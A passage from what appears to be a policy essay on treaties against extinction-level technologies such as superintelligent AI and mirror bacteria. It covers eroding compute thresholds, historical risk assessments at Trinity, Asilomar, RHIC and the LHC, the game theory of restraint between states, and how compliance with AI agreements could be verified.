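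The amendment is well designed but has not taken effect. Two-thirds of the members have to accept it first, and by 2025 only a handful had done so. The Montreal Protocol's members avoided this problem by writing a procedure for tightening limits into the original treaty. States that want an adaptable treaty should do the same, because adding the procedure later requires the slow ratification it is supposed to replace.

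A weapon is dangerous because somebody intends to use it, but ASI and mirror bacteria might kill everyone by accident. A ban based on purpose would therefore not cover a company that builds ASI to cure cancer, or a biologist who makes mirror bacteria out of curiosity. A general rule for such technologies has to refer to what they could do, whatever their makers intend. MIRI's draft defines ASI by what it could do, but in practice it relies on a compute threshold because nobody can safely test for that ability.

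### How quickly a compute threshold erodes

A nerve agent is equally lethal every year, but a compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Developers can eventually stay under the limit while training a dangerous model that would once have exceeded it.

Suppose a dangerous model needs ten times as many operations as a treaty allows. If efficiency improves by a factor of *k* each year, the gap closes after log 10 / log *k* years. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold improvement a year. A sixfold improvement is slightly faster than the fastest rate in their range. The slow rate in the last row is an invented figure for a world that restricts AI research.

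| Yearly improvement | Tenfold gap closes in | Ten-thousandfold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 1.2 times | 12.6 years | 50.5 years |

If the number of operations needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a tenfold margin would disappear in about two years, roughly the time it took to add Novichoks to the chemical schedules. If it falls sixfold a year, the margin would last just over 15 months. The last column shows how soon a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^22, the level below which MIRI's draft would let people train models without permission.

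Regulators can lower the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains. The European Commission can amend the threshold in the EU AI Act, and can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities. But a lower threshold requires monitoring smaller computers. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. The cluster of sixteen H100 chips that MIRI's draft exempts from registration could perform that many in three days. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the limit would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^20, which the same cluster could reach in a little over two hours. Inspectors would then have to visit a very large number of small sites, and the worry about surveillance would become much more serious.

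The table suggests that restricting research, as MIRI's draft would, could gain decades if it worked. But Deutsch's objection applies most strongly to this most durable version of the ban, because it lasts by preventing the growth of knowledge. The rates are also uncertain. Popper warned against treating a trend as a law, and a single discovery could close a tenfold gap in a month.

### Which commitments survive

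The objection defeats any commitment that cannot be revised and so depends on its drafters predicting future technology correctly. A permanent compute threshold fails within a few years on ordinary assumptions. A closed list of banned inventions will miss the next dangerous one, and a pact that covers one famous threat, with no way to add others, leaves its members exposed to threats they have not thought of.

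The objection weakens the case for an indefinite ban on a whole field of research but does not refute it. Supporters of such a ban have to show that the danger is grave enough to justify losing unknown discoveries, some of which might have saved lives, and they need to accept regular reviews. The loss is much smaller for a narrow ban, such as one on mirror bacteria.

The objection barely weakens duties to investigate, notify and monitor, because states can carry them out without knowing beforehand how technology will develop. A general ban on building things that could kill everyone can also withstand it, as long as the treaty's members have a body that can turn the ban into specific limits and tighten them quickly, and old limits stay in force until the members agree on new ones.

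Sceptics can't argue that the danger is remote because the future is open-ended, since they don't know what people will invent either. They can fairly object that a government joining a treaty with adaptable rules accepts future limits it can't read when it signs, some of which other people will write. The Montreal Protocol's members accepted this for a known group of chemicals, most of which industry was learning to replace. Nobody has a replacement for advanced AI, and its leading developers would be giving up far more.

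## How well procedure has worked when developers assessed their own extinction risk

Duties to investigate remain useful when the future is unpredictable, but they protect people only if investigators would notice a real danger and somebody would then act on it. Past investigations provide some evidence about this. Physicists have asked whether an atomic bomb or a particle collider might destroy the world, and biologists have asked whether new kinds of organism might start an unstoppable epidemic, though most of these scientists also wanted the work to go ahead.

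### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. That would release more heat and cause more fusion, perhaps until the whole atmosphere had burned. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated the probability as very low. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and they decided that only further experiments could rule out the possibility.

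When the Manhattan Project exploded its first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case for safety in a classified report in 1946. For a fire to spread through the atmosphere, each newly heated region has to gain more energy from fusion than it loses. Very hot air loses energy fast because its electrons give off X-rays that escape through the surrounding air. The three physicists deliberately assumed a high rate of fusion, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety margin shrank as the air got hotter, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have heated the air that much. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed. One of them recalled that, for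 security reasons, nobody had told them directly why the data mattered.

This was a good argument, though it came late. The physicist Adrian Kent finds it convincing. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) also notes that the three allowed a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way and wanted further work.

The probability that people cite for this episode is much less well supported. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. (Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.) With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk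 of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton did say it. If he did, a senior scientist on a secret project had his own limit for the risk of ending the world, and nobody outside the project could have challenged it.

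By the time of the test, the question had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that General Groves, the project's director, was annoyed at first but later decided that Fermi had calmed people's nerves.

### Asilomar

Biologists were much more open about their doubts. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

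In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. Berg's group gave no probability of disaster. They feared hard-to-treat infections and cancer, which would be terrible on a large scale but fall far short of extinction. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied with the request.

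About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, with lawyers and journalists present, and agreed to lift most of the moratorium, with conditions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. That same year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard until a panel of mostly lay residents had studied them. The panel let the experiments go ahead with extra safeguards.

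The NIH then relaxed its rules in stages in response to evidence. NIH scientists tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the virus was far less infectious in this form.

This is about as well as procedural precaution has worked. The scientists stopped before doing the work they feared, replaced the halt with conditions, and loosened the conditions as they learned more. But most of the people at Asilomar wanted to use the new methods, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to them. The NIH rules also didn't bind private companies. The danger seems to have been small, so nobody knows whether a large one would have led the same people to give up the research for good.

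### Strange matter and the cosmic-ray argument

In 1999 people began to ask whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on near New York, could destroy the Earth. They worried most about strange matter. Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third. If it were stable, and the collider made a negatively charged lump of it, the lump might draw in ordinary nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet. Most physicists thought several steps in this scenario were false.

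Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists to investigate. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider. A team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, made its own assessment. Both groups had theoretical reasons for thinking the collider safe, and both added an argument from observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, often at very high energies, without destroying it, so such collisions can't be very dangerous.

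However, a cosmic ray hits something at rest, so whatever it produces flies on at great speed and is less likely to interact with other matter. A collider's beams meet head-on and can leave slower products, which have more time to do harm. The CERN team therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Any strange matter they made would slow down and eventually become part of new stars, which it would destroy. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. The team concluded that running RHIC for ten years carried a risk of at most one in 50 million.

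Kent multiplied that figure by the six billion people then alive, which meant that a risk at the limit would equal 120 expected deaths. The least reassuring of the Brookhaven panel's limits came to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would authorise a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN team called Kent's calculation "absurd" when New Scientist raised it with him.

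The physicists had also misread their own numbers. The CERN team wrote that its result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a risk of one in 500 million per year adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period. In its first draft, the Brookhaven panel wrote that limits on the risk as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed its reassurances and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

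All of these numbers are upper limits. Kent stresses that the real risk may well be zero, and the panel regarded its theoretical arguments as sufficient without the limits. But the laboratory had used the limits to reassure the public. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original draft, and Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that draft in April 2003.

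### Black holes at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a different worry, that it might create a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the arguments about this risk changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has hidden extra dimensions. In its 2003 safety report, CERN argued that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists had predicted but never observed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned another study.

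Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the result in 2008. They gave several reasons to expect black holes to evaporate. If black holes don't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and the charged ones that cosmic rays make would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If black holes instead become neutral, in some theories they would grow too slowly to matter. In the other theories, similar black holes would already have destroyed the dense stars called white dwarfs, but astronomers see many old ones.

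The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider used more than one argument, which was much better than relying on a single one, but the reviewers were still close to the project. All five members of the safety group belonged to CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, assessed the risk with Giddings, who worked elsewhere but already had an approved visiting position at CERN. They found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group strengthened this to "no conceivable danger", and CERN's scientific policy committee called the group's report "proof". CERN's chief scientific officer said in 2007 that officials had instructions to describe the probability as zero.

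John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety report, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", meaning that the cosmic-ray argument had always settled the matter. But a reviewer who is sure of the answer is less likely to find a mistake.

Wilson cites an estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees that the LHC had a one-in-50-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ellis said Rees had told him that he never made an estimate and saw no risk. The figure equals the CERN team's upper limit for RHIC, so someone may have mistaken that limit for an estimate about the LHC.

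Opponents of the LHC sued in several countries and lost everywhere. Wilson reports that an American appeals court refused to hear Walter Wagner, who had a background in nuclear physics, because he had shown only "potential adverse consequences" and no "credible threat of harm". Germany's Constitutional Court found the opponents' theories unsubstantiated. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order without giving reasons. CERN also has legal immunity in its host countries as an intergovernmental organisation.

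Judges have sometimes been bolder about ordinary dangers. Johnson quotes an American court that said in a 1946 case about coal mining beneath a railway that it "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". He accepts that judges can't check the physics of black holes, but they can ask who did the assessment, what those people stood to lose, and how many judgement calls the argument contains. A judge who asked these questions about the LHC would have found reasons for doubt. Those doubts could justify ordering a review by outsiders, but alone they hardly justify stopping the machine, since the same questions would raise doubts about most large projects.

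### What a one-in-a-billion claim is worth

Suppose a careful report puts the chance that an experiment will destroy the world at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument's being sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

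The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance of a flaw. In their example, the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is one is also one in 1,000. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if the physicists improved their result to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

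The assumed error rate is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when a great deal is at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would behave. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 2007, a magnet at CERN failed during a test because of a simple error about forces that four engineering reviews had missed.

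It is much harder to say how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails, because a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous. The table keeps the report's claim at one in a billion and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
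| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Someone who thinks world-destroying black holes are absurd will prefer the last row, and the formula can't be used to prove them wrong. But it shows that their confidence comes from a general view of how nature works, and that the report's calculation adds very little to it.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no good argument for a figure that low, and said that physicists and other specialists should look for one before the LHC went ahead. CERN had already started the machine and didn't wait for such an argument.

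A second argument, like a second assessor, helps greatly if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the original example drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. But Kent warned that the theoretical case for RHIC's safety and the limits from observation were not independent, since the limits also relied on theory. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations separately, and having a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment.

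### How small a risk is small enough

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticising a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Wrongly dismissing such a risk could lead to human extinction, so people who want to set it aside must meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to examine it.

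Price took a rough number from aviation. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one accident for every ten million flights. He suggests one in ten million as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species, but doesn't specify whether this applies to each model, each year or the whole technology. Toby Ord's guess of one in ten for unaligned AI this century is a million times higher. But the bound itself looks too generous, because with eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction equals 800 expected deaths.

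Kent reached a far stricter limit by starting from British rules on nuclear waste. These required some risks of killing a small group, typically about five people, to stay below one in a million a year. A disaster that killed everyone would kill roughly a billion times as many, so a consistent limit would be about one in 10^15 a year. He thought the limit might be one in 10^22 if future generations count equally.

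Such limits are consistent, but I doubt that any regulator could use them. They are millions of times lower than the natural risk from large asteroids, which Kent put at about one in 100 million a year. By the formula above, no single argument by fallible people could show that a risk was that small, unless the catastrophe was almost impossible even if the argument failed. Kent admitted that his limits might prevent some worthwhile experiments. It is easier to follow his practical advice to agree on an acceptable limit before anyone proposes a particular experiment, do the research well in advance, and include experts with no stake in the result.

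### Mirror bacteria

The December 2024 warning about mirror bacteria came close to following that advice. Some of its 38 authors had worked towards mirror-image life, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped trying to build a mirror cell after studying the danger. Others were immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease, who had no mirror-cell research of their own to defend.

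Many food molecules have a handedness, like gloves, and would be the wrong way round for a mirror bacterium. It might still survive, because ordinary bacteria can already live on some nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, according to a 299-page technical report. The same mismatch would protect it from viruses that attack bacteria, which could not infect it. The immune system might also struggle to cut up its proteins, a step that helps the body recognise an invader.

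The paper gave no probability. It estimated that building such a bacterium would take at least ten years and recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. It also recommended that funders state that they would not pay for such work. Putting pressure on funders is sensible, since a project that long needs steady money.

Scientists and policymakers discussed mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, and at further meetings in Paris and Manchester that year. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. The committee is only advisory, so its recommendation does not bind states or laboratories.

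Researchers still disagree about how early to stop work towards mirror cells. A mirror-image ribosome (the machine that builds a cell's proteins) could make some useful drugs much cheaper to make, but it would also be a major part of a mirror cell. Each step towards a mirror cell may look harmless and useful, which is the problem Vredenburgh raised about AI.

### Independence, timing and the power to stop

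| Activity | When the assessment came | Who could have stopped it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | From three years before; full report a year after | Leaders of the project | Nothing |
| Recombinant DNA | Before the feared experiments | The scientists, later their funders | A short halt, then safety rules |
| RHIC | Shortly before it started | Brookhaven and the US government | Revised claims; no delay |
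| LHC | During construction | CERN and its member states | New safety arguments; no delay |
| Mirror bacteria | At least ten years before anyone could build one | Funders and governments | Some researchers gave up the goal |

In these cases, assessors changed what people did only when people had little to lose by stopping. Berg's colleagues paused some experiments, and the mirror-life researchers gave up a goal that was at least a decade away. By the time CERN published its last major safety study, it had spent 14 years and, by the mid-range estimate Wilson reports, at least $8 billion. A reviewer who found a fatal flaw that summer would have had to tell thousands of colleagues that they had wasted much of their careers.

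Independent experts are hard to find in particle physics, because by CERN's count half the world's particle physicists do research there. But outsiders don't need to be able to run the whole calculation. Kent found the worst mistakes about RHIC's safety with simple multiplication. The mirror-life group needed immunologists at least as much as people who build cells. For AI, specialists in security, statistics and accident investigation could do similar work without having a career at any of the leading companies.

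Good judgement is of little use if somebody can overrule it. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers first recommended a delay, then gave in when NASA objected, and the shuttle exploded with seven people on board. NASA's management had been aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while the engineers Richard Feynman questioned afterwards estimated it at about one in 100. The engineers who gave the warning had no power to stop the launch, and the outside evaluators whom AI companies have promised to admit have no such power either.

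### We can only study the cases we survived

Developers' perfect record in assessing their own extinction risk does not show that their assessments are reliable, because nobody would be left to record a case where they wrongly judged a technology safe. This weakens the argument that defenders of self-assessment can make from the atomic bomb and particle colliders, where experts correctly said that testing the bomb and running the colliders would not cause human extinction.

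Even without that problem, the record is small. Four of the five activities in the table went ahead. If each had carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 66% chance of surviving all four. At 1% each, the chance would have been 96%. We therefore can't tell from survival whether each risk was one in 100 or one in a trillion.

The safety case for RHIC had the same flaw, and the collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it in 2005. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that high-energy collisions are harmless, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived, even if most planets have not. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by looking at when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before a disaster had time to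 strike, but the Earth formed fairly late. Ord and colleagues report that the corrected risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year.

The safety record of human institutions can't be corrected for survivorship bias, because nobody can compare our history with the histories of less careful civilisations. It is more useful to count the mistakes that left survivors to record them. The reversal on black holes, the Brookhaven panel's withdrawn reassurances and the miscalculated Castle Bravo explosion show that experts assessing their own work make mistakes far more often than once in a billion times, though they don't show that the first bomb or the colliders were dangerous.

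Outsiders found some of the mistakes in the physicists' reasoning about colliders because the physicists had published it. The report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere stayed secret until 1979. By then, the nuclear powers had tested bombs thousands of times more powerful than the one at Trinity.

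## Whether states would join, comply and be caught cheating

Governments competing over a dangerous technology usually keep their work secret, unlike the physicists who built the colliders. A treaty would require them to give up an advantage and trust a rival to do the same. There is some evidence on whether they would join, comply and be caught cheating, but none of it comes from a treaty against extinction.

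### When restraint pays

Suppose two states must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous technology or race to build it. Let mutual restraint be worth 0 to each. A state that races alone gains an advantage *g*, and a state that falls behind loses *b*. If one state races, the chance of extinction rises by *p*. If both race, it rises by *q*, and neither gets ahead. Extinction costs each state *L*. One state's results are then:

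| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −*b* − *pL* |
| Race | *g* − *pL* | −*qL* |

While the rival restrains, racing is worth *g* − *pL*. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when

*pL* > *g*.

A state does better to comply only if the chance of extinction that defecting would add, multiplied by the loss from extinction, exceeds the advantage it would gain. If a rival is already racing and a second racer would add little to the danger, the advantage is likely to be greater, and the state does better to join in.

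The incentive to race depends heavily on *p*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *g* and *b* are both 10, *L* is 1,000, and *q* is a tenth larger than *p*. A state then no longer gains by racing alone once *p* exceeds 1%.

| Added risk if one state races | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race alone | 8 | −2 | −40 |
| Fall behind | −12 | −22 | −60 |
| Both race | −2.2 | −13.2 | −55 |
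| Confidence in the rival needed to restrain | No amount is enough | 81% | 11% |

If the risk is 0.2%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between AI companies, but if it is 5%, this is a coordination game, in which each state does best by copying the other. A government that thinks the risk is large does better by holding back even if there is only an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. If it puts the risk at 1.2%, it needs to be fairly sure that its rival will hold back.

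If one government puts the risk from a technology at 0.2% and another puts it at 5%, the first will race, and the second will race too once it realises this. A penalty for cheating can make up for the first government's lack of concern. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and the other members then impose a penalty *F*, restraint is stable when *pL* + *dF* > *g*. In the 0.2% column, *dF* has to be more than 8. Inspection also gives a worried government grounds for believing its rival has stopped.

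### Students and shared disasters

Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested in 2008 whether people would pay to avert a shared loss. They divided students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability they knew in advance. A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20.

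| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected money for someone who pays nothing in a failing group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Students responded to the risk roughly as the game predicts. But even at a 90% risk, when success was clearly worth the price, half the groups failed, most of them narrowly.

In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate to prevent a loss when they don't know how much effort will be enough. Groups of ten bought chips for a common pool. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could propose a target and make non-binding pledges. Most groups reached 150, and groups did about as well when the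 loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, groups contributed so little that the loss was almost certain.

If a group knows it needs 150 chips and has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. But if the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5-cent payment added, a €1 chip returns 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group, so each player would prefer that someone else buy it.

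AI resembles the version with the uncertain threshold, since nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. A treaty limit of 10^24 operations is precise, but governments would know that a run slightly above it is probably harmless. The limit changes their incentives only if the other members punish the first breach or treat it as the end of the treaty. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often cooperated if the range of possible thresholds was narrow. Research that narrows the uncertainty about where the danger begins could therefore help diplomats secure cooperation, as well as helping engineers.

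Students playing for small sums are a poor guide to how often states will cooperate. They were strangers with equal stakes, they risked money they had just been given, and they could not inspect or punish one another. Comparing the versions of the experiment is more informative, because the same kind of people played each version and only the uncertainty differed. The comparison suggests that agreement will be harder while governments do not know where the danger starts, but we cannot infer from it how much harder.

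### Do treaties change what states do?

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a synthesis of 224 studies of the effects of treaties. From a meta-analysis of the 82 better studies, they concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In other fields, including security, human rights and the environment, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to improve results. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing norms and expectations than through slow legal processes.

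This is discouraging for a treaty that relies on good faith, but it does not prove that adding enforcement would make any treaty work. States may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most of their arms and trade agreements partly because those agreements require little that states would not have done anyway. A ban on a leading industry would require a great deal. Studies of this kind also cannot easily measure disasters that did not happen, the result that matters most here.

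Finke expects that great powers in an AI agreement would face only minor material penalties for violations and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep gaining from trade with the others, and Finke is unsure that such gains will remain once AI is advanced. The meta-analysis gives some support to the idea that norms influence states, but it suggests that reputation alone would be a weak safeguard. Finke also mentions a stronger arrangement in which members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could stop a cheat by withholding its key. Nobody has built such a system on that scale, and each government would have to trust its rivals not to use the keys in an unrelated dispute.

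### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal to put nuclear technology under international control was never adopted, so compliance was never tested. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would be able to go anywhere, and no country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

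The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with states banning and destroying nuclear weapons first and settling inspection later. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not get past a Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

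Stalin might have refused any version, and historians disagree about how sincere either side was, but the terms were bad for the country that was behind. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its research while the Americans temporarily kept their bombs and permanently kept their knowledge. China could make a similar complaint about a freeze on AI, since Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. MIRI's draft treaty would give both countries the veto that Baruch refused, which makes it easier for China to join but makes the treaty harder to enforce against either country.

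Many states later accepted nuclear inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke attributes this to a stronger belief in the danger, and notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three or more. The treaty was also easier to accept because countries without nuclear weapons got help with civilian reactors and the five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals. A ban on ASI could not exempt its most powerful members in the same way, because their projects are the most likely to succeed.

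### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, when it was already expanding its biological weapons programme. A network called Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, hid much of the work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, smallpox and plague for use as weapons.

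In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

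The treaty had given nobody the job of detecting cheating, and it took about 17 years for an accident and a defector to expose it. Some Soviet officials said afterwards that they had never believed the United States had really ended its own programme, which President Nixon had renounced in 1969. If so, the lack of inspection both let the Soviet Union cheat and left the United States with no way to show that it was not cheating.

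### Why the ozone treaty did better

Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. Much of this success came from the incentives. In the terms of the game above, the United States stood to gain from restraint whatever other countries did. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting these chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, largely by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country took part.

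Poorer countries had less to gain, so richer members set up a fund to pay for the poorer countries' switch to substitutes. Members also agreed to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. A country that refused to join would lose access to a market, and this threat grew as more countries signed. The treaty had a procedure for adopting later changes quickly.

Some people cheated anyway. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used in making foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. The next year, scientists using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

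So the system detected an undeclared violation and got it corrected. But this took about six years, and it worked because CFC-11 drifts through the air to instruments in other countries. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but a secret AI project might be finished in months and would release no such gas.

### What inspectors could see of AI development

Inspectors can at least count AI chips. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways for states to verify agreements about AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. If each caught 30% of violations and their failures were fully independent, together they would catch about 88%. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually use these methods to check compliance with rules on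 large-scale AI training and use, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the equipment.

Large projects are the easiest to find. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites and electricity records should reveal a cluster of that size. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft, however, the cluster could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The other members would have less than two months to notice the run, agree on what it was and stop it.

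A cluster of 1,400 chips would be harder to spot. It needs about two megawatts, which would not look odd in a factory, and could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in just over eight days. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. One per cent of that middle estimate would be enough for such a cluster, if the chips performed like H100s.

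Scher and colleagues propose searching for existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, spying, power consumption data and tips from insiders. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. But finding a chip does not show who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules because Chinese firms could use advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains.

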